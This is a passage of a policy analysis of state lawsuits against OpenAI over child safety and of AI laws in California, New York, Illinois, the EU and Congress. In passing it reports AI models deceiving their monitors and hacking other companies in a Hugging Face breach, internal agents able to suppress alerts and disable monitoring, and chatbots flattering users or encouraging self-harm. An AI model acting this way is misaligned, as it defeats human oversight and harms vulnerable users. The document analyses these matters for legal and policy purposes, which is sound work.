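Florida's most promising target is probably the line about teenagers that OpenAI posted on LinkedIn. A parent would take "by default" to mean that the protection works without anyone turning it on. "Helps" is a weaker claim, and OpenAI's lawyers will surely rely on it, because a protection can help without preventing every harm.

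What OpenAI knew when it published the line depends on the date, which Florida doesn't give. If it was spring 2026, OpenAI was already using age prediction, which supports the claim. But the software had reportedly mistaken about 12% of minors for adults, and those teenagers would have received the adult version by default. Florida points out that parental alerts worked only for linked accounts, but it doesn't mention this error rate. It alleges that ChatGPT had no way to verify ages, which overlooks the system OpenAI had begun to introduce in January. Adam Raine's death is weaker evidence against a 2026 post, because he died before these protections existed.

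A court would have to find that a reasonable parent would take the line to mean that ChatGPT recognises and protects nearly all teenagers, and that this was misleading. It would also have to find that the claim worked to parents' detriment, for example if they allowed or paid for something they would otherwise have refused. To win a penalty, Florida would have to show that OpenAI knew or should have known the claim was misleading. An internal record of the 12% figure would greatly help Florida show this.

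Florida also calls the same line fraud, which is harder to prove. Fraud normally requires that the speaker knew the statement was false and that someone relied on it, but Florida alleges only that OpenAI knew "or should have known". OpenAI could have avoided much of the risk by adding that it estimates users' ages and sometimes gets them wrong.

### Ten more states

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. They share lawyers, and their complaints contain large identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix noted. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

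The eight states object to OpenAI's statements about safety and to other things that gave people a reason to trust it, such as its nonprofit origins and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. The ratings may be the better evidence, since parents use them to decide what a child can download. Montana adds a claim under its privacy law, and Iowa adds one about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents, which follows from the Hugging Face breach.

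When Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced the suits, she quoted Altman's remark to *Politico* that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). The remark suggests that OpenAI expected some harm, but it is awkward evidence of deception because Altman made it publicly.

Texas sued OpenAI on 23 October, alleging deceptive safety marketing and a failure to protect young users (Kite, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*). California followed on 16 November with a suit that centres on the Hugging Face breach. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI promised safety and security while developing models that deceived their monitors and attacked other companies' systems. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up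 profits from the practices he calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The campaign is bipartisan. Bonta and Arizona's Kris Mayes are Democrats, and the other nine attorneys general are Republicans.

OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and that outside experts review its policies and the chatbot's behaviour. It also says that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reported these figures, and also that Laura Zimmerman of Common Sense Media questioned whether the company knows which of its users are teenagers. An average also gives little information about the few heaviest users,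 such as Adam Raine.

Timing may give OpenAI a better defence, because all of the incidents in the October suits may predate its launch of ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. That could weaken the case for new safeguards, though not the case for penalties over earlier claims. The states reply that the current version may be no less dangerous, and Common Sense Media's tests give them some support. OpenAI responded to California that every major AI lab faces the problem of models that misbehave, and that since July it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

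### The settlement with Meta

The states had already used this strategy against social media companies. In October 2023, 33 states sued Meta together in federal court, and others sued separately. They alleged that Meta had designed Instagram and Facebook to keep teenagers hooked, collected children's data without their parents' consent, and misled the public about the dangers. For example, they argued that Meta published figures showing that users rarely saw harmful content, while its own user surveys found that many did.

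In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenage addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. Meta must also add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, AsiaOne reported. The measures apply only to Meta, which quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI has likewise told the states that it wants industry-wide policies.

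The suits against OpenAI make the same three arguments, citing sycophancy and imitated emotion instead of endless scrolling. Kentucky had already applied this approach to chatbots when it sued Character Technologies in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* called the state's complaint a template that other states could adapt to their own statutes.

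Meta's settlement shows that such suits can produce a large payment and product changes, but it is a limited guide to how OpenAI will fare. The states had spent nearly three years on the case and had obtained many of Meta's internal documents. The settlement also didn't decide whether the states' legal arguments were right. OpenAI may be in a weaker position than Meta in one respect, because Section 230 probably protects a chatbot's replies less than it protects users' posts.

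### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they tested for harm to children before and after release, how they made money from engagement, how they enforced age limits, and what they told users and parents about risks.

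The commission used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Companies must answer its orders, so it can obtain records that outsiders can't, such as data on how often age checks fail. But the public may wait years for the results. The commission sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and didn't publish its report until September 2024.

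Several companies announced protections for teenagers that autumn. The inquiry may have added to the pressure on them, but lawsuits and press reports were also pushing them to act. The states still had to build their own cases, and the complaint Florida filed nine months later cites no findings from the inquiry.

### Free speech and regulation by lawsuit

The First Amendment gives little protection to misleading advertising, so a state has a stronger case when it challenges OpenAI's statements about ChatGPT than when it challenges ChatGPT's statements to users. However, OpenAI could argue that its mission statement and research papers are contributions to public debate rather than advertising. Florida's complaint about ChatGPT's use of the word "I" is even riskier, because it treats the chatbot's manner of speaking as the false claim. That would again raise the question of whether a model's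 output is protected speech, which Judge Conway left open in the Setzer case.

Another objection is that attorneys general are making policy that legislatures should make. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, wrote that Florida's suit gives other plaintiffs a model to follow and shows lawmakers which problems might need a statute. Eleven courts could each reach a different result. If the suits settle, lawyers will negotiate the rules in private, and each settlement will bind only the company that signed it.

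The reply is that legislatures have already acted, by writing consumer statutes broadly enough to cover new products. *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, says that no law has an exemption for AI. This is a good answer when a state asks a company to stop making false claims. It is much less convincing when Florida asks a judge to set the terms on which OpenAI may build its next model, because a law about honest selling gives the judge little guidance on that.

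### Whether companies will promise less

If states punish companies for broken safety promises, lawyers will advise companies to make fewer of them. In 2002, for example, California's Supreme Court held that Nike's public defence of working conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, which made it easier to sue the company over inaccuracies. Nike then withheld its next corporate responsibility report, citing the case, and did not publish another until 2005.

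Users would benefit if companies dropped some of their safety assurances, because a parent who hears no assurance may watch a child's use more closely than one who has heard a false one. Silence isn't a complete defence, since a company can deceive by leaving out a serious danger, and a legal claim of unfairness doesn't depend on a promise. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep talking about safety, because schools and parents want to hear about it.

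The greater danger is that companies will stop publishing bad news. Bonta cites OpenAI's report in October that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report a month later that more capable models are harder to supervise. He would have had less evidence against a competitor that found the same problems and didn't disclose them. Attorneys general could reduce this danger by seeking lower penalties from companies that disclose a failure promptly and correct any earlier claims it disproves.

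## Laws that bind developers and chatbot operators

Two California statutes that took effect in January 2026 require AI companies to disclose some of what they know, and New York, Illinois and the European Union have their own rules. Some of these laws cover developers of the most powerful models and deal mostly with catastrophes, such as biological attacks. Others cover companies that offer companion chatbots, and protect users, especially children. Both kinds probably apply to OpenAI, but in the United States a user's suicide falls almost entirely under the chatbot laws.

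### Frontier developers in three states

California's SB 53, as set out in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must do the following:

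- Publish a safety framework and follow it.
- Publish a report with each new model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and says how far outsiders took part.
- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months.
- Report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts lives in imminent danger, the company has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.
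- Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about how well it follows its framework. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can seek penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. A company can be penalized for failing to comply with its own framework, so the frameworks that companies once published voluntarily are now enforceable. However, the company still decides how strict its framework is, and it can loosen the text if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the penalty clause mentions only large ones.

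SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to deal with critical safety incidents, but only when they report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. The OpenAI employees who discussed calling the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter would probably not have qualified.

**New York** passed a stricter bill in June 2025 that would have prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The final version, the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies much of SB 53 word for word and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

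New York's law is tougher than SB 53 in a few respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. Penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation. The reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Large developers must pay for the office, which can write further rules on reporting and publication, so New York could ask for more information without passing another statute.

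**Illinois** adds an independent audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have experience with people who understand frontier model safety. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the company can require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

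Illinois law therefore settles several questions that the September 2026 accord left open, including what independence means and whether the public sees the findings. But the Illinois auditor checks whether a company complied with the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must assess and reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines.

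A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers of general-purpose AI models can comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have the same duties and must show in some other way that they meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

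The Act also applies to the finished product. Providers must make sure people know they are talking to an AI system. Since February 2025, the Act has banned systems that exploit a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A companion chatbot that manipulated lonely teenagers into staying online might break that rule. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

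| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
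| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new office for registration | Attorney general; the agency for registration | European Commission |
| Highest main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Can an injured user sue under it? | No | No | No | No, but national law may allow a claim |
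| Would one user's suicide be reportable? | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | Possibly |

All three state laws preserve other legal claims, so a family can still sue for negligence or a defective product. In Europe, the new Product Liability Directive may help an injured user.

### When one death counts

The three states define a critical safety incident in nearly identical words. An event must fit one of four descriptions:

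1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true. This means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped control.
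3. The developer loses control of a model and someone dies or suffers an injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round its controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

One death is enough under the first and third descriptions, but Adam Raine's would not have met either. The first would not apply because nobody had stolen the model. Under the third, his parents' lawyers could argue that a chatbot that ignores its developer's rules on self-harm is out of control, but the statutes use that idea for a model that escapes human authority, and a court would probably read "loss of control" the same way. The second description would not apply even if a thousand users died, because each death would be a separate incident.

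The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it doesn't fill this gap. It wouldn't cover a user who tells a chatbot that he is about to kill himself.

The EU definition of a serious incident is much wider. It includes incidents that directly or indirectly lead to a person's death or to serious harm to their health, including their mental health. Under the code, a developer has 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm. A developer could still dispute whether its model had led to a death, which is the central question in the Raine case. But it would have to consider that question within days, and a regulator could later ask how it had reached its answer.

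There is a case for limiting these reports to catastrophes, because emergency officials could do little with thousands of ambiguous accounts of distressed users and a health agency would be better placed to study them. But no American state has given a health agency that job, so SB 53's definitions would leave a state with no official record of the deaths that have led to most of the lawsuits over chatbots.

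### Companion chatbots in California and New York

California's first chatbot law, SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), has also been in force since January 2026. It covers systems that give human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, along with some video game characters and voice assistants.

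This definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its maker intended, so the law could cover ChatGPT as well as Character.AI. The Future of Privacy Forum warned in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* that companies would have trouble telling whether general-purpose products were covered. A chatbot that remembers its users and comforts them when they are upset is hard to describe as only a productivity tool.

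The law requires an operator, the company that makes the chatbot available, to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the protocol's details. If people could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator has to tell them it isn't. When the operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexual images and direct encouragement of sexual conduct.

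From July 2027, operators must send California's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that gives the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describes the company's protocols. The report doesn't include deaths or injuries. A rise in referrals could mean that more users were in danger, or only that the software flagged more of them.

Unlike the frontier laws, SB 243 lets an injured person sue. They can seek a court order, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. They must show that a violation caused the injury, which could be difficult because the central duty is to maintain a protocol. A company whose sensible protocol failed in one conversation could argue that it had complied. A family might reply that a protocol that fails repeatedly in long conversations does not meet the law's "for preventing" requirement.

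New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to have a way to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. They must also remind all users, adults as well as children, that the companion isn't human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but the law doesn't give users a right to sue.

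### Adam's Law

SB 243 did little for children whose age the operator didn't know. On 10 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a second, much more detailed statute, SB 1119. Its sponsors called it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, as Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) reported.

Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that a phone's operating system will usually supply a user's age bracket when they download an app. For web users, operators must meet a standard that the attorney general is still writing. The draft allows facial age estimates and government ID, but doesn't let operators rely only on asking users their age.

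GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which reproduces the statute, lists what operators that admit children must do from July 2027. Before releasing or substantially changing a chatbot, they must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. By default, they must turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, although they can offer memory to 16- and 17-year-olds if they add effective safeguards. Children may chat for up to an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, so children whose parents never link an account will get the strictest version. Many of OpenAI's controls, by contrast, now do nothing until accounts are linked.

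The law also goes further than most into what a chatbot says. An operator must take reasonable measures to stop it from:

- encouraging self-harm, drug use or disordered eating
- discouraging a child from telling a suitable adult or professional about a health or safety problem
- expressing romantic interest or claiming to have emotions
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- giving "excessive praise or flattery"

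The last item effectively bans sycophancy towards children. It will be hard to apply, because people disagree about how much praise a nervous 14-year-old should get for a poem. The ban on encouraging emotional reliance also needs to be applied carefully, so that chatbots don't respond coldly to a child in distress. Rules about what a chatbot says are more open to a free-speech challenge than rules about memory or time limits.

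When an operator determines that a child poses a credible and imminent threat to their own life, it must notify a parent whose account is linked (unless that could seriously endanger the child), connect the child directly to a crisis line, or do both. A company can therefore comply without alerting a parent. The exception for dangerous homes would have protected the fictional girl with an abusive father in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests.

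Independent auditors will check compliance and certify their findings under penalty of perjury. The attorney general can obtain an audit report "for cause" but must keep it confidential. GovBuddy says that the public will get an annual report on the audits, starting in 2028. Prosecutors can sue over violations, and so can a child who suffers actual harm or a parent on the child's behalf. Before the governor signed the bill, a California State Senate press release said that families could sue over crisis referrals, notice to parents, default settings and harmful replies. It didn't list a missing risk assessment or audit as grounds for a family to sue.

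Adam's Law seems to leave a six-month gap in California's protections for minors. When it takes effect on 1 January 2027, it removes the duties SB 243 places on companies towards users they know are minors, but most of the duties that replace them don't begin until July. Until then, companies would still need a crisis protocol, but California's chatbot statutes would no longer require break reminders for minors or measures against sexual content.

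### Other states and countries

Colorado's 2026 chatbot law requires companies to estimate users' ages on any conversational AI service open to the public, so the requirement doesn't depend on how a companion is defined. Eichen and Leong say that Colorado's draft regulations would accept largely the same age-estimation methods as California's. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The ban might apply to a chatbot character that presents itself as a therapist, as one that Sewell Setzer used allegedly did, but it is harder to apply to a general chatbot that gives comfort without claiming to treat anyone.

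Australia regulates through codes that its eSafety Commissioner registered in 2025. Since March 2026, the codes have required companion chatbot services to keep sexual material and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating away from children, so riskier services have to check ages. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million, far more than any of the American statutes allows for a single violation. In October 2025, the commissioner used her legal powers to make Character.AI and three smaller companies explain how they protected children.

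Britain's Online Safety Act began as a law for social media. It covers services where users share chatbots they have made, which probably includes Character.AI, but it can miss a chatbot that talks to one person at a time. In February 2026, the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. That would address sexual images of real people, but a chatbot can worsen a user's delusions for months without producing anything illegal.

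Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 were more interventionist than any of these. They proposed that a human take over a conversation when a user clearly states an intention to commit suicide, and that the company contact a guardian or emergency contact. At ChatGPT's scale, OpenAI would need a very large staff to do this, and many users would find that a stranger had joined a private conversation.

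### A suicide attempt in Fresno

Suppose a 15-year-old in Fresno, California, talks to a popular chatbot for six weeks. The company that runs the chatbot is a large frontier developer and trained the model behind it. She writes that she wants to die. The chatbot gives her a hotline number, but over the following days it agrees that her family would be better off without her. She attempts suicide and survives. Her mother finds the conversations and writes to the company.

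What the law requires depends on the date.

| Law | What the company must do beforehand | What it must do once it knows |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243, if this happens in December 2026 | Have a crisis protocol, publish it and refer her to a crisis service; if it knows her age, remind her to take breaks | Include the referral in its first annual count |
| Adam's Law, if this happens in September 2027 | Assess risks to children; establish her age or protect everyone; limit memory and time; take reasonable measures against harmful replies; connect her to a crisis line or alert a linked parent if the threat is imminent | In some cases, tell a parent and keep the conversations for three years |
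| SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk | Nothing |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | Similar duties to SB 53, from their starting dates | Nothing |

In December 2026 the company may have complied with SB 243 despite what its chatbot wrote, because it had a protocol and gave her the number. Her family could argue that the law also requires a protocol for preventing harmful content, and that this one failed. If they proved a violation that contributed to the attempt, they could recover their actual losses. They could also sue for negligence and a defective product, and a breach of SB 243 would strengthen the negligence claim.

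By September 2027 her mother would have a much better case. If the chatbot remembered earlier conversations by default or let her talk for five hours at a time, the company would have broken a specific rule, and the logs would contain the evidence. The company would also have to defend the measures it took to prevent replies that encouraged her. The statute requires reasonable measures, so the company would not automatically lose because one such reply got through.

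Adam's Law is less clear about what a company must do after the attempt. Its duties to inform a parent and keep records apply if the company has already sent a parental alert, or if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed "based on the child user's conversations" with the chatbot. The quoted phrase could describe how the company learned of the event, in which case a letter from her mother might not be enough to trigger the duties. It could also describe why the child harmed herself. The company could then deny knowing that the conversations were the reason, as OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. A court may well choose a reading that protects the evidence, and a company that expects a lawsuit usually has to keep relevant records anyway.

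Adam's Law requires companies to store conversations in a form they can export, and it preserves parents' right to request a child's data under California's privacy law. This is an improvement for parents like Megan Garcia, who says Character Technologies withheld her son's last messages. But the law doesn't require companies to hand over conversations immediately after a death.

If she lived in Milan, the company might also have to report her injury to the AI Office within 15 days. California would not require the company to report her injury to any state authority.

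### Enforcement so far

The best-known accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it treated as highly capable at hacking. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against such a model acting deceptively or undermining its overseers, and that OpenAI had released it without them. As Fortune reported, OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model could also act autonomously over long periods, which it didn't think this one could do.

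The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no penalty under SB 53 had been reported by early December. If the case reached court, the judge would have to interpret a framework that OpenAI wrote itself. Companies have an incentive under the law to write clearly only if courts resolve ambiguities against them. Otherwise, vague frameworks are safer for them. A large developer faces a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

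Another limit of SB 53 is that it may not have required OpenAI to report its July breach of Hugging Face to the state. No one was hurt and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion, so the breach would count as a critical safety incident only if the model had deceived OpenAI in a way that increased catastrophic risk. Even then, OpenAI might say that the deception happened in a test designed to provoke hacking. The law's penalty clause also doesn't provide for the court-ordered changes and surrender of profits that California's attorney general wants in his November suit over the breach.

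Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on critical safety incidents. The report will combine the incidents and remove names, so readers may learn how many there were without learning which companies were responsible.

In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up ways to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). He vetoed a bill that would have restricted replacing mental health workers with AI.

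### Three bills in Congress

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI or companion chatbots comparable to state laws. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills that month, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that President Trump remained opposed to regulation.

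*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals members had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- **FRONTIER Act.** Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill relies on independent organisations to check models. It is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
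- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill also uses independent checkers, but a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This draft from two Democrats and one Republican would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet government standards, and regulators could limit how fast companies increase their capabilities. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

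Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest measure, but most of it would not take effect for 18 months. Its liability rule would probably help a company that an AI agent hacked more than a user who harmed himself after a conversation with a chatbot, because the user isn't a third party.

In October 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law. It would settle nationwide whether a chatbot is a product, which judges now decide case by case.

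This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will expire. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, which Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control.

### Whether federal law should override the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law can override state laws on the same subject. AI companies have asked Congress to pass such a law, arguing that they can't build a different product for each state. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In an executive order that December, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. He also asked for a federal law that would override state AI laws except those on child safety. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the state laws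 stay in force unless a court or Congress blocks them.

In July 2026, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte backed the first version of the FRONTIER Act, which aimed to set national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws, a change that Hashim and colleagues call remarkable. Obernolte has not formally backed the revised version.

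The three state laws on frontier developers differ less than complaints about a patchwork suggest. They use nearly the same definitions, and a company that reported every incident within 72 hours would meet all three general deadlines. Each law also lets state officials accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict, though in Illinois the federal rules must also include comparable independent audits. Strong federal rules could therefore remove much of the duplication without Congress overriding the state laws.

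Chatbot operators have a better argument for a national standard, because state laws differ in which products they cover, how companies must establish a user's age, and whether families can sue. A national standard could spare a small company from building several age-check systems and protect children in states that have done nothing. Its effect on children in California would depend on the text. A federal minimum would leave Adam's Law in place, while a federal maximum could remove the law's time limits and right to sue, even if Congress replaced them with nothing comparable.

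## Voluntary commitments and regulation compared

Any federal law would add to the promises, statutes and court-made duties that already apply to the same few companies. The table gives one recent example of each.

| | Whom it binds | How precise the duty is | Who verifies it | What a breach costs | Who can change it | What a harmed person gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government pledge: the September 2026 accord | The six companies that signed | Vague; each company decides what its controls are for | An auditor the company hires | Bad publicity | The signatories | Nothing |
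| Company framework: OpenAI's or Anthropic's | The company that wrote it | Firm in places, but the company judges what is sufficient | Mostly the company | Bad publicity, unless a law makes the text enforceable | The company | Nothing directly |
| Transparency statute: California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Exact on deadlines; the company sets its own safety standard | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | The legislature, though companies can rewrite their frameworks | Nothing directly |
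| Chatbot statute: Adam's Law, mostly from July 2027 | Companies that offer companion chatbots to children in California | Exact on time limits and memory; "reasonable" measures on replies | Independent auditors and prosecutors | Lawsuits by prosecutors and families | The legislature | A right to sue over actual harm |
| Liability: negligence and defective products | Any company whose product injures someone | Open until a judge or jury applies it | A court, after the injury | Compensation, sometimes punitive damages | Judges, case by case, and legislatures | Money, if they can prove the cause |

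Only the chatbot statute and the courts offer anything to people who have already been harmed. A vague duty can still be strong if someone independent decides what it means. Negligence law requires only reasonable care, but it can cost a company far more than Adam's Law, which limits a child to two hours a day and is easy to check. A California jury may one day decide whether ChatGPT's replies to Adam Raine were careless, although no statute at the time set a standard for them. The accord is just as vague, but its signatories interpret it themselves.

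The five also overlap. Eleven states now use OpenAI's safety assurances against it, and SB 53 lets California penalise a company that ignores its own framework. BBB National Programs, which runs self-regulation schemes, points out in *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* that regulators and courts often refer to voluntary standards. A company that signs a loose pledge may therefore help set the standard a judge later applies to it.

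### The case for self-policing

On the day he signed the accord, President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", the Associated Press reported. He also promised never to "stifle the growth of a technology" that he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution.

The advantage of voluntary commitments that is easiest to document is speed. The White House obtained its first pledges in 2023, about two months after it called in the chief executives, while New York's frontier AI law will take effect about 18 months after the legislature first passed it.

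Expertise is another argument for voluntary commitments, since most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, and governments can rarely match their pay. Companies can also try several approaches before a legislature settles on one. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the 2023 pledge, reports that several people valued the promises as prototypes that policymakers could watch in use. Safety frameworks support this view, since companies wrote them voluntarily before California required them.

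Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulation standard in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but noted that it left questions unanswered. Four days earlier, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) had also written that a federal framework could benefit both consumers and industry if it overrode state laws, because a patchwork of rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

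Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, gives a more practical reason in *Governing AI Without Agencies*. Congress is slow and divided, and recent Supreme Court decisions have made it easier for companies to challenge what federal agencies do. Self-regulation, with the government ready to step in, may be the most that Washington can manage.

Gavoor says, in a passage that City Journal quotes, that companies adopt voluntary rules "in part to stave off federal or state intervention". If that is right, self-regulation works best when companies fear government intervention. Trump removed some of that fear on the day of the accord by saying that the federal government would not support calls for "guardrails". Most of the remaining pressure in the United States comes from state laws and lawsuits, which many supporters of self-regulation would like to curb.

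The idea that pledges are a first draft of later law describes the frontier statutes well but hardly describes the chatbot statutes, because no pledge specified how a chatbot should treat a suicidal user.

### The case for binding rules

A company that restrains itself may lose customers to one that doesn't. If OpenAI alone limited teenagers to two hours a day, some of them would switch to a competitor's chatbot when they reached the limit. Adam's Law sets the same limit for every companion chatbot that admits children in California, so no company there loses customers to a competitor by obeying it. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the Associated Press that reducing AI's harms would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. He said the American public bears the burden of that race.

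Pledges also don't cover companies that don't sign them, such as Character Technologies, while a statute applies whether or not a company agrees to it.

A signatory to a voluntary commitment may do very little. The 2023 pledge asked companies to reward outsiders who found flaws in their AI systems. Transformer reported that OpenAI's reward programme excluded problems with its models. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman thought that even a programme with such gaps arguably complied, because the pledge was so loosely worded. Chris Painter of METR said that "eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth". The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly concluded that the accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

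Companies can withdraw a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026, while a legislature has to vote in public to repeal a law. That requirement protects laws but doesn't guarantee they will stay intact. New York weakened its frontier AI law before the law took effect.

### What the chemical industry's promises achieved

The best evidence on self-regulation comes from older industries. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later the main American trade association for chemical makers adopted Responsible Care, a programme all its members had to follow.

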